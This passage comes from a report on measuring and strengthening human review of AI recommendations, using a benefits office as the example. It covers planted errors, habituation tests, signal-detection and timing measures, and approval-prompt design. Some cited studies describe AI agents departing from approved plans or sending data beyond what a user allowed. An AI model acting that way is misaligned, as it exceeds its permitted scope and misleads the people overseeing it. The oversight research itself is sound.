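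There is less evidence from the workplace. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Much of the performance data is secret, which makes the benefit hard to check. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image. Double reading is a demanding comparison because a second reader costs much more than an occasional test case.

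### Why frequent planting overstates the catch rate

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

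Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer, and they missed a much lower percentage of the cancers than radiologists had during normal work. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the later session may have differed from a working day in other ways, such as how closely the radiologists expected someone to check their answers.

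When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they report one, rather than becoming worse at seeing them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target (*g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46) but didn't significantly change their ability to distinguish targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in reluctance, so the average may be too high.

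Planting many errors could increase an office's false-override rate as well as its catch rate. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but they also raised more false alarms.

The strength of the effect is less certain for people reviewing a model's recommendations. Almost all of this research concerns visual search, and the shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. People who get that feedback keep learning that there was nothing to find. Claims officers seldom learn the right answer, so the effect on them may be weaker. Feedback on planted errors alone should have the opposite effect, because it reminds people that errors exist.

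The benefits office needs many planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely, but planting many makes the test less realistic. Suppose the office handles 5,000 claims a quarter and the model gets 100 of them wrong. Adding 97 planted errors and 97 matched correct cases would raise the share of wrong recommendations that officers see from 2% to 3.8%. The measured catch rate might be accurate while the planting continues, but it would overstate how well officers check at the normal error rate. If the office planted only ten errors a quarter, the share would barely change, but collecting 97 would take almost two and a half years. An organisation with 50,000 claims a quarter could plant all 97 in one quarter and raise the share only from 2% to 2.2%.

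If a small office plants errors frequently, the measured rate will probably be too high in every quarter, but a fall from one quarter to the next would still be informative if the planting frequency stayed constant. To estimate the everyday rate, the office can compare teams that receive planted errors at different frequencies, or check the result against a blinded sample of real claims. Airports do something similar when they run covert tests alongside TIP.

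### Fabricated cheating alerts

A study of online exams shows how much instructions can affect the result, and why a catch rate should be reported with a second number. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested the proctors who review recordings of the Duolingo English Test, which universities use for admissions. Software flags test takers whose typing rhythm suggests they are copying text, and a proctor accepts or rejects the alert.

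The researchers attached fabricated alerts to 170 completed sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found cheating. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision couldn't harm them. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were fake, and rejected 50% of the fake ones. Ortmann Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, reports that reviewers consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy measures, which hadn't revealed the problem.

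Duolingo then reworded its guidelines. The old version listed irregular typing as a sign of copying, although typing had already triggered the alert. The new version removed that sign, added the presence of an outside source, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. Five months after the first test, the researchers repeated it with 170 other sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of the fabricated alerts. Over the same period, the share of genuine alerts from the software that proctors rejected rose from 9% to 13%.

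The rise from 9% to 13% could mean that proctors had begun to dismiss real cheating. Without this second pair of figures, the new wording would look like a pure improvement even if proctors had merely become more suspicious of every alert, because they would then also have rejected more fabricated ones.

The extra rejections of genuine alerts could also be an improvement, because nobody knows how many of those alerts were right. Suppose 18 in every 100 were wrong, and proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the fabricated ones. They would then have rejected 9 of the 100 under the old wording and about 13 under the new one, and every rejected alert would have been wrong. If every genuine alert was right, all four extra rejections per 100 were mistakes. Assuming again that proctors reject wrong alerts as often as fabricated ones, the new wording reduced total mistakes only if more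 than about 10% of genuine alerts were wrong. Belzak and colleagues suggest settling the question with confirmed or simulated cases of cheating, which would serve as the matched correct cases in the procedure above.

The study also compared two successive periods. The sessions and the exam's design differed between them, and the proctors may have too, so the wording may not explain the whole increase. Duolingo could have tested the wording's effect more convincingly by giving the new guidelines to a random half of the proctors.

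The average also hid large differences between groups of test takers. In the first test, proctors rejected 68% of fabricated alerts about Western test takers, 40% of those about Indian test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so these percentages are rough. Such a gap would be hard to detect in an ordinary log, where biased reviewing can't be separated from real differences in how often people cheat. Planted alerts remove this problem because everyone in the comparison is known to be innocent.

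### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors deceives reviewers, and staff who discover a secret test may stop trusting the office. The office can avoid most of this by announcing that some cases are planted without revealing which. Airport screeners, for example, know that TIP is used to monitor them. The announcement may make officers more careful, which would raise the measured catch rate, but if the planting is permanent, real claimants also benefit from the extra care. The office should also promise not to discipline anyone over a few missed errors, since the results for one person are too imprecise to justify it.

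Reviewing fake cases takes a modest amount of officers' time. In the office with 5,000 claims a quarter, 194 planted and matched cases add about 4% to the officers' work. Even if each took 30 minutes, the total would be 97 hours, compared with more than 2,400 for adjudicating real claims. Preparing convincing cases takes further time, and the effort may not be worthwhile for an office with few claims.

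A more serious risk is that a planted refusal could stop someone's allowance if the block fails. Duolingo avoided this by using sessions that already had a final result, and the benefits office could do the same with copies of closed claims. It could also change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its test with dangerous commands, and then return the real recommendation for a proper review. Both methods can still cause delays. A fake alert in an emergency department takes a doctor's attention from a patient, so a hospital should run such tests in a simulation, even though they are less realistic there.

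Reviewers may also learn to treat review as a search for planted errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted threat. An officer could make the same mistake by deciding that a claim isn't a test and no longer checking it.

Some airport screeners say they recognise planted items because the items look artificial. To measure this effect, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners 600 images from a real airport, with and without the planted item. In about one image in six, the item lay at an unnatural angle to the other contents, and screeners found these items more easily. The researchers estimate that without such flaws the airport's miss rate would have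 been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The distortion was small, and choosing moderately cluttered bags would reduce it further.

Written cases could be easier to recognise than X-rays, since an officer may remember an unusual name or hear about a case from a colleague. The office can test for this by planting some new errors in every period and comparing the results with those for reused errors of similar difficulty. If officers catch the reused errors more often, they are probably recognising them, and the office should rely on the results for the new ones.

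## Telling learning from habituation

A reviewer who overrides less and works faster may have learned, become better calibrated or become habituated. They may also be tired, or the model may have improved. The code-review study is ambiguous for this reason. Yu and colleagues saw approvals rise and comments fall, but couldn't tell whether the code was right. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) re-examined the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and found that the comments people still wrote were about as varied, specific and actionable as before. Approvals changed before the comments' technical detail did, so the wording gave no early warning.

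To separate the explanations, an organisation needs measurements on which they disagree.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below follow from the definitions of the terms, and no single experiment has tested them all. Fatigue means tiredness that affects any work a person does and goes away with rest. The calibration column describes a reviewer who has become more willing to accept, and the last column describes one who hasn't changed.

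| Measurement | Learning | Calibration | Habituation | Fatigue | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Rises | Falls | Falls | Falls late in a shift | Same on old errors, may fall on the harder ones that remain |
| False-override rate | Falls | Falls | Falls or stays the same | Can move either way | Little change |
| Time on wrong and right cases | Both shorter, wrong ones usually still longer | Shorter where the model has a good record | Both shorter, and the gap narrows | Gap narrows late in a shift | Gap stays the same |
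| The model's reliability changes | Overrides follow the errors | Checking follows the new record once the reviewer knows it | Little response | No response | Overrides rise if errors return |
| After a break | Most of the gain remains | No change | Checking partly recovers, then fades again | Checking recovers | No change |
| Changed display, same information | No gain | No change | Checking recovers for a while | Little change | No change |
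| New kinds of error | Little gain unless the skill transfers | Catch rate falls as it does for familiar errors | Catch rate falls unless the error looks very different | Catch rate falls late in a shift | Same as before |
| Working without the model | Same or better | Same | Same at first | Also worse late in a shift | Same |

The catch rate alone separates learning from the other explanations, but it drops with both calibration and habituation, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Tired and habituated officers both do better after a break. To tell fatigue from habituation, the office can give officers some claims to review without the model late in the afternoon. A tired officer will do badly on these too, while a habituated one should do about as well as usual.

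If the model improves, the catch rate on real errors can fall because the easily spotted errors have gone. The office therefore needs a fixed pool of planted errors, whose difficulty stays the same when the model changes.

### Tests from research on habituation

The scientific criteria for habituation come from experiments on reflexes. Thompson and Spencer listed nine in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. In *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, Davis and Egger give the example of a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell. After many rings, the cat stops turning, but it may turn towards the bell again if a mouse runs past before the next ring.

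Rankin and colleagues' definition of habituation, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes a weaker response caused by dulled senses or tired muscles. The cat hasn't gone deaf, because the bell still produces the same electrical activity in the early part of its hearing system. Its muscles aren't tired, because a different stimulus can still make it turn.

A benefits office could turn three of the criteria into tests. In each test, the office chooses officers or claims at random and measures the catch rate on planted errors. It should also record whether officers open the documents, because habituation weakens checking.

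| Criterion | What happens to a habituated response | Test in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | It returns at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while | Move half of the officers to other work for two weeks, then compare them with colleagues who kept reviewing |
| Dishabituation | It returns to the old stimulus after something new happens | Halfway through a session, give half of the officers an unfamiliar ten-minute task and the others a ten-minute pause, then compare them on the usual screen |
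| Stimulus specificity | It stays stronger for a stimulus that differs from the repeated one | Show a random half of claims in a new layout with the same content, then compare the two halves |

Officers may have habituated even if their response doesn't recover after a break. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes revised criteria under which some effects of repetition last for days or weeks, and the response can fade faster after each recovery. The office should therefore keep testing for several weeks after officers return, because a good result on the first day could disappear within days.

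The test for recovery after something new includes a ten-minute pause for comparison, because rest alone might help. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* used the same comparison in fruit flies. Researchers exposed the flies to an odour until they stopped jumping away from it, then shook some of them and let the others rest. When the exposures had been at least a minute apart, the shaken flies jumped more than the rested ones, which pointed to habituation. When the gaps had been shorter, the two groups responded similarly, which suggested fatigue.

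The new event must give officers no information about the model. If a manager interrupts them to warn about errors, they may check more because they have learned something. A lack of recovery is weak evidence against habituation. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults' brain responses to a repeated tone weakened, and a tone of a different pitch produced a stronger response. But the response to the original tone did not recover afterwards, perhaps because the new tone was too similar to it.

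Changing the display might simply make the evidence easier to find. The office can reduce this risk by preparing several layouts that officers find equally clear at the start and varying which one they normally see. Habituation can also depend on the surroundings, according to *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021), so to test the layout, the office should keep the room and the rest of the software the same.

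More frequent stimulation usually weakens a response faster, so a busy team may look more habituated than a quiet one. But Davis and Egger describe experiments in which animals given a stimulus at long intervals showed the larger lasting decrease in response when researchers tested all the animals at the same interval. *Habituation* (2023) argues for a common test like this whenever researchers compare training procedures. For the office, this means giving both teams the same batch of claims at the same pace.

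*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* derives predictions about rewards from the same list, so there is a precedent for using the list elsewhere, although a claims decision is much more complicated than a reflex. A positive result on one of these tests would show that repetition had weakened checking, but not how much this contributed to the fall in catch rate.

### Sensitivity and threshold

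Signal detection theory uses the catch rate and the false-override rate to calculate two different numbers. It assumes that each recommendation raises some doubt in the reviewer, that wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average than correct ones, and that the reviewer overrides when the doubt exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity (d′) is the difference, in standard deviations, between a reviewer's average doubt about wrong recommendations and about correct ones. The threshold is how much doubt the reviewer needs before overriding, measured from the midpoint between those two averages.

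d′ = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

threshold = −½ × [z(*c*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4.7%) is −1.67. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, as part of a commercial test they are developing. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same theory to human oversight and extend it to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

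Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo review recommendations from a model that is wrong 6% of the time. Each starts with a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 4.7%, which gives a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.67), or about 1.9. Six months later, each reviewer's overall override rate has fallen from 8.0% to 4.7%, and each takes half as long per review.

| | Catch rate | False-override rate | d′ | Threshold | Errors after review |
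|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 60% | 4.7% | 1.9 | 0.71 | 6.8% |
| Ana after six months | 70% | 0.5% | 3.1 | 1.03 | 2.3% |
| Ben after six months | 25% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 7.7% |
| Cleo after six months | 46% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 1.07 | 5.2% |

The three reviewers look identical in the log. Ana has become much better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and now removes more than half of the model's errors. Ben has become worse at it, and his reviews leave more errors than the model would make alone. Cleo is exactly as good at it as before, but she now has to be more doubtful of a recommendation before she overrides it. She misses more errors than at the start but gets more decisions right overall, because she makes less than half as many false overrides.

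#### Whether a higher threshold is justified

Whether Cleo has calibrated well depends on the harm that each mistake does. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off, which in this report's terms becomes

best threshold = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × harm of a false override ÷ harm of a missed error] ÷ d′

If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, the best threshold for someone with Cleo's sensitivity is 1.43. She moved from 0.71 to 1.07, so she had been overriding too readily and has corrected about half of the gap. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the best threshold is 0.23, so she was already too reluctant to override and has become more so.

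#### Problems in calculating d′

A small test can produce a catch rate of 100% or a false-override rate of 0%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. If Ana catches 68 of 97 planted errors and overrides none of 97 matched correct cases, her corrected false-override rate is 0.5 ÷ 98, or 0.5%, and her d′ is 3.1. If she overrides one of the correct cases, the corrected rate rises to 1.5% and d′ falls to 2.7.

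The office can get a steadier figure for *f* from real claims. Ana overrides the model on about 467 of 10,000 claims, and a second officer can decide those 467 without seeing her answers. About 47 of her overrides will be false, out of roughly 9,400 correct recommendations.

The formulas also assume that a reviewer's doubt varies as much for right recommendations as for wrong ones. This can fail when the file shows no sign of some of the model's errors, because reviewers can't tell those errors from correct recommendations. The calculated d′ may then change even if only the threshold has moved, so a small difference in d′ between two people with very different thresholds is weak evidence that one is better at spotting errors.

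Published studies may define "hit" and "false alarm" differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. This gives the same d′ but reverses the sign of the threshold. The paper also counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, so its figures cannot be compared with figures that cover every case.

Finally, d′ reflects what reviewers do, which may differ from what they notice. Raees and Papangelis quote a definition of appropriate reliance that requires both telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. An officer who spots the back pay but accepts the refusal to avoid writing a justification has the same d′ as one who never opened the payslip. Review time can sometimes distinguish these two officers.

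### What review time can show

People get faster at almost any task they repeat. The improvement is usually large at first and then levels off, and a simple version of this practice curve is

time on case number *n* = time on the first case × *n*^(−*b*)

If an officer takes 30 minutes over his first claim and *b* is 0.3, he'll take about 15 minutes by the 10th claim, 7.5 by the 100th and just under 4 by the 1,000th. Over the next thousand claims, his time per claim should fall by only about a fifth. If it halves, he has probably changed how he works.

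Habituation, like learning, tends to be fast at first and then level off, so a curve with this shape can't prove that a reviewer is learning. Learning should also improve accuracy. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and their accuracy improved over repeated sessions along a similar curve.

#### Separating faster evidence-gathering from lower caution

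A person can also get faster by accepting more mistakes. Drift-diffusion models separate this trade from real improvement by using the times and the accuracy of decisions together. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, for example "accept" or "override". Three quantities affect the time:

- the drift rate (*v*), which is how quickly evidence builds up towards the right answer
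- the boundary separation (*a*), which is how much evidence the person wants before deciding, and so measures caution
- the non-decision time, which covers everything else, such as opening the file and clicking a button

In the simplest version, where the person starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size,

share of right decisions = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × *v*))

average decision time = (*a* ÷ 2*v*) × tanh(*a* × *v* ÷ 2)

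The table shows two ways for an invented reviewer to halve their decision time. The units of time are arbitrary.

| | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Decision time | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Gathers evidence faster | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 99% |
| Becomes less cautious | 1.0 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 79% |

The two changes usually happen together. Reinhartz, Strobach and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed*, analysed data from 30 people who spent four weeks deciding whether pairs of faces, numbers or patterns matched. Each person did up to 30,000 trials over 20 sessions. The drift rate rose throughout the training, while caution and non-decision time fell mostly in the early sessions.

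Some of that early fall in caution may be sensible. *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years* cites earlier work in which people were too cautious at first and moved closer to the best level with practice. Its own results suggest that people stay less cautious when they return months later. A fall in caution during a reviewer's first weeks is therefore less worrying than one that begins after half a year.

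A reviewer's starting point can also shift. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes the starting point as a preference the person has before seeing any evidence. A reviewer who starts closer to "accept" will accept faster, override more slowly and miss more errors. An average time over all decisions would hide this, so the office should report times for acceptances and overrides separately.

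Most offices won't be able to fit these models to their own logs. Reinhartz's participants made quick perceptual judgements and learned after each trial whether they were right, whereas a claim takes minutes and involves several documents. Reinhartz and colleagues cite simulation-based recommendations of at least 125 decisions, with at least 4% right and at least 4% wrong. Ana gets only 2.3% of her decisions wrong, so her ordinary claims would include too few errors. Some versions of the models cover people who use automated advice, such as the one for air traffic control in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. An office without a specialist can still apply the main lesson by always interpreting speed together with accuracy.

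#### Time on wrong and right recommendations

A more practical measure is how much longer a reviewer spends on wrong recommendations than on correct ones. Suppose Ana and Ben have these average times:

| | Correct recommendations | Wrong recommendations | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the start | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Ana after six months | 4.8 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
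| Ben after six months | 5.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |

Ana moves quickly through sound recommendations but still slows down when a claim is wrong, while Ben spends the same time on every file. Ana must be reading, because nothing on her screen except the text sets the wrong claims apart.

In this comparison, the office should stop the clock when the reviewer first chooses an answer, because typing often makes overrides take longer. Wrong recommendations may also involve thicker files, which is another reason to use planted errors and matched correct cases. The office should look separately at the errors the reviewer accepted. If Ben had spent longer on those too, it could have meant that he noticed a problem and decided not to act on it.

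Finding no gap in review time is weaker evidence than finding one. An expert who always opens the payslip first may spot back pay in seconds and reject a faulty refusal faster than she could confirm a sound one. If her catch rate is high, the missing gap is no cause for concern.

A long review isn't proof of careful checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when the stakes were higher, but also tended to follow wrong advice more often. They may have spent the extra time finding reasons to agree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests two warning signs: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews that don't get longer as the work becomes more complex. The second sign is more informative, because the first could also mean that reviewers are getting faster with practice.

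Peh and colleagues record time in their test but leave it out of the score, because a candidate who sends the AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest. An office that sets targets for review speed would reward the same behaviour.

### When checking less is rational

A reviewer who checks a reliable model less may be using their time well. In the models of monitoring that *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes, people weigh the value of checking against the effort it takes, as the claims officer did when deciding whether to open a payslip. Once errors are rare enough, a check takes him more time than it saves.

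Less checking can reduce errors. At the start, 6.8% of decisions were wrong after Ben's review, compared with 6% for the model alone. If he had checked a random half of his claims with the same skill and accepted the rest, his catch rate would have fallen to 30%, his false-override rate to about 2.4% and his d′ from 1.9 to 1.5. But the final error rate would also have fallen, to 6.4%, because he would have made half as many false overrides. A lower d′ therefore doesn't prove habituation, since it can also come from a decision to check fewer claims.

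Some researchers go further and suggest that habituation itself may be rational. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when jolted. Contracting interrupts feeding, so the organism does better if it stops responding to harmless jolts. On this view, each harmless jolt is evidence that the next one will be harmless too.

That argument works less well for a claims officer. *Stentor* would probably suffer for ignoring a dangerous jolt. But when the officer accepts a wrong refusal, the screen moves on to the next claim as it does after a correct one. He learns almost nothing about the model from a thousand uneventful acceptances unless he later finds out which were right. The model's record justifies checking less only if the reviewer has seen that record, for example through appeals, audits or his own earlier checks.

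#### The test that decides

Reviewers' effort falls in both cases, so the office has to find out what makes it rise again. A reviewer who has rationally cut back should respond to news about the model's accuracy and ignore a cosmetic change, while a habituated reviewer should respond to the cosmetic change and ignore the news.

Suppose a new version of the model makes more mistakes on claims with irregular earnings. The office randomly assigns its officers to four groups. One group gets a notice about these mistakes, another gets an equally prominent notice about an unrelated matter, a third gets a new screen layout, and the last sees no change. The office then measures how often officers open the payslips and how many planted errors they catch.

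| What the officers see | If they had rationally cut back | If they were habituated |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about irregular earnings | More checking of those claims, and it lasts | Little change, or a brief rise on all claims |
| Unrelated notice | No change | Perhaps a brief rise on all claims |
| New layout | No change | A rise on all claims that fades |
| No change | No change | No change |

The unrelated notice is necessary because any new message might revive attention for a while. The clearest sign of a rational response is that officers increase their checking only on claims with irregular earnings, since officers who were merely startled would have no reason to single those out.

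While the test is running, every group's real claims with irregular earnings need a second check, because only one group has the warning. The office must also tell officers the truth. If the model hasn't changed, the office can give one group the model's actual error rate for each type of claim. Officers who already knew these rates won't change much, but those who were relying on a mistaken impression should.

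An officer may respond to both the notice and the layout, in which case both explanations are partly right. The result also helps explain only why an officer checks less. Even if he has cut back rationally, the office still has to decide whether his catch rate is good enough.

### A minimum measurement plan

An office has to plan its measurements before it introduces the model, because if it starts measuring after overrides have fallen, it has no earlier data for comparison.

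For a month before they start using the model, officers decide a sample of claims unaided, and the office measures each team's accuracy against an answer key. The office takes a second baseline during the first month with the model, measuring *c*, *f*, d′, the threshold and review times. It needs both baselines because officers are still getting used to the screen in that first month and may be unusually cautious.

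The office should also prepare its planted errors and matched correct cases in advance and hold back some kinds of error for later. Peh and colleagues recommend including statements that are surprising but true, because people who suspect everything would do well on a test with only obvious errors. In the benefits office, one might be a true statement that a claimant's earnings doubled in March.

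Throughout the year, officers decide a small random share of claims without the model, as a comparison group. If their accuracy falls on these claims as well as on claims with the model, the cause may be fatigue, harder cases or a loss of skill. If it falls only on claims with the model, the cause is more likely to be how they use the recommendations.

**Staggered start.** The office introduces the model to groups of officers at different times, in random order. On any given date, all the groups then work with the same version of the model and similar claims, but have different amounts of experience with it. Suppose three groups start in January, April and July, and the office tests them with the same pool of planted errors. These invented catch rates would point to a change in the reviewers:

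| Test date | January group | April group | July group |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 60% | Not started | Not started |
| End of June | 50% | 60% | Not started |
| End of September | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The catch rate falls by ten points with every three months of experience, regardless of the date. If all three groups had scored 40% in September, the office would look for a cause that affected everyone, such as a backlog or a new screen. With only three groups, a change of manager in one could distort the pattern, so assigning start dates to individual officers is better where possible. Officers who start later may also hear about the model from colleagues, which would make the groups more alike.

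**Schedule.** The office can collect most of the data in the background and save the more expensive tests for when it needs them.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Every claim | Recommendation, model version, final decision, documents opened and active review time |
| Every month | Planted errors, matched correct cases and a blinded second review of real claims |
| Every quarter | *c*, *f*, d′ and the threshold for each starting group, with confidence intervals, and times on wrong and right recommendations |
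| Every six months | Held-back kinds of error |
| After a harmful decline | The test with notices and layouts, then the break test if the cause is still unclear |

Each group needs about 100 planted errors per period, so a small office may have to use two starting groups or compare half-years instead of quarters.

**Decision rule.** Before the first results arrive, the office should write down how harmful each kind of mistake is and what it will do about each result. The main figure is

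harm after review = *p* × (1 − *c*) × harm of a missed error + (1 − *p*) × *f* × harm of a false override

If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the three reviewers produce these totals per 10,000 claims:

| | Harm |
|---|---|
| Accepting every recommendation | 6,000 |
| Everyone at the start | 2,842 |
| Ana after six months | 1,847 |
| Cleo after six months | 3,437 |
| Ben after six months | 4,820 |

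The office then compares the current harm with the harm at the start, using the same *p* for both so that a change in the model doesn't hide a change in the reviewers. It also compares the current harm with the harm of accepting every recommendation, this time using the model's latest error rate.

- If harm is lower than at the start, the office keeps the step as it is and continues the schedule, even if overrides or review times have fallen. This applies to Ana.
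- If harm has risen by more than a margin set in advance, say 15%, and the confidence interval excludes zero, the office runs the test with notices and layouts to find the cause. This applies to Ben and also to Cleo, whose d′ hasn't changed.
- If harm is no lower than it would be without review, the office changes or removes the step without waiting to find out why it failed.
- If the confidence interval is too wide to tell, the office collects more data and does not record the result as a pass.

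## What to change when checking weakens

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason reviewers are catching fewer errors. Reducing the number of prompts helps an officer who gets too many, but it won't restore a skill he has lost. The first step depends on the results of the measurements in the previous section.

| What the measurements show | Likely problem | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|
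| The same reviewers catch less as prompts pile up in a session | Too many decisions | Fewer, larger decisions, or review of risky cases only |
| Checking recovers for a while under a new layout | A repeated display | Warnings that vary in appearance |
| d′ is steady, but the threshold is too high for the harm of a missed error | Overriding takes too much work, or reviewers underestimate the harm | Equal effort for accepting and overriding, and facts about the harm |
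| Reviewers keep missing one kind of error until someone tells them about it | Poor feedback | Feedback on missed errors and practice with real failures |
| Accuracy also falls on claims without the model, and rest doesn't restore it | Lost skill | Regular work without the model |
| Rested reviewers with all the evidence can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones | No ability to judge the matter | A different reviewer, or no confirmation step |

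### Fewer and larger decisions

A developer who approves one plan instead of 40 commands has more time for the decision and can see what the commands are for. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, although the two kinds of request differ in other ways.

Constant prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

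The main risk of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judged the agent's work by how good the plan looked. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Taking part in planning and execution helped them fix errors, but plausible plans still misled them about when to trust the result. Taking part also increased their mental load, and on some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

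An organisation that approves plans therefore still needs a confirmation prompt before consequential actions and departures from the plan. The prompt should show what the action would do in combination with the steps already taken. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the report. A request to send the report looks harmless unless the prompt shows that it contains those rows.

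Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested four prompts for such cases in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
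| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the combined statement over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

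Compared with the short description, the fullest prompt raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points and the false-override rate by 6. If approving an unsafe request and rejecting a safe one do equal harm, the fullest prompt is better only where more than about 16% of requests are unsafe. If approving an unsafe request does ten times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 2%. The fullest prompt also takes 17 seconds longer to review, which would add 28 minutes to a day with 100 prompts, so it suits a small number of consequential actions.

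Current products tend to do the reverse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most informative displays come with plans and file edits, while the far more common prompts to approve commands usually show one line of raw code.

A new display also needs testing with planted errors, because users' impressions of it can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

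### Sending people the riskiest cases

Choosing which claims to review by risk can make the same reviewer useful again. The reviewer in the break-even example catches 40% of errors and overrides 2% of correct recommendations. Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 claims, and a risk score places 150 of those errors among the 1,000 riskiest claims.

| Claims reviewed | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
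|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| The 1,000 riskiest | 60 | 17 | 157 |

The model is wrong on 15% of the riskiest claims, well above this reviewer's break-even point of 4.8%, and on only 0.6% of the others. But routing depends on how well the score ranks the errors. If the office uses the model's own uncertainty as the score, the model's confident mistakes will bypass the reviewer.

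The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening tested routing on a large scale. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and interim results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the image without the marks. Radiologists made the final decision in every case. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each image without AI.

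| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

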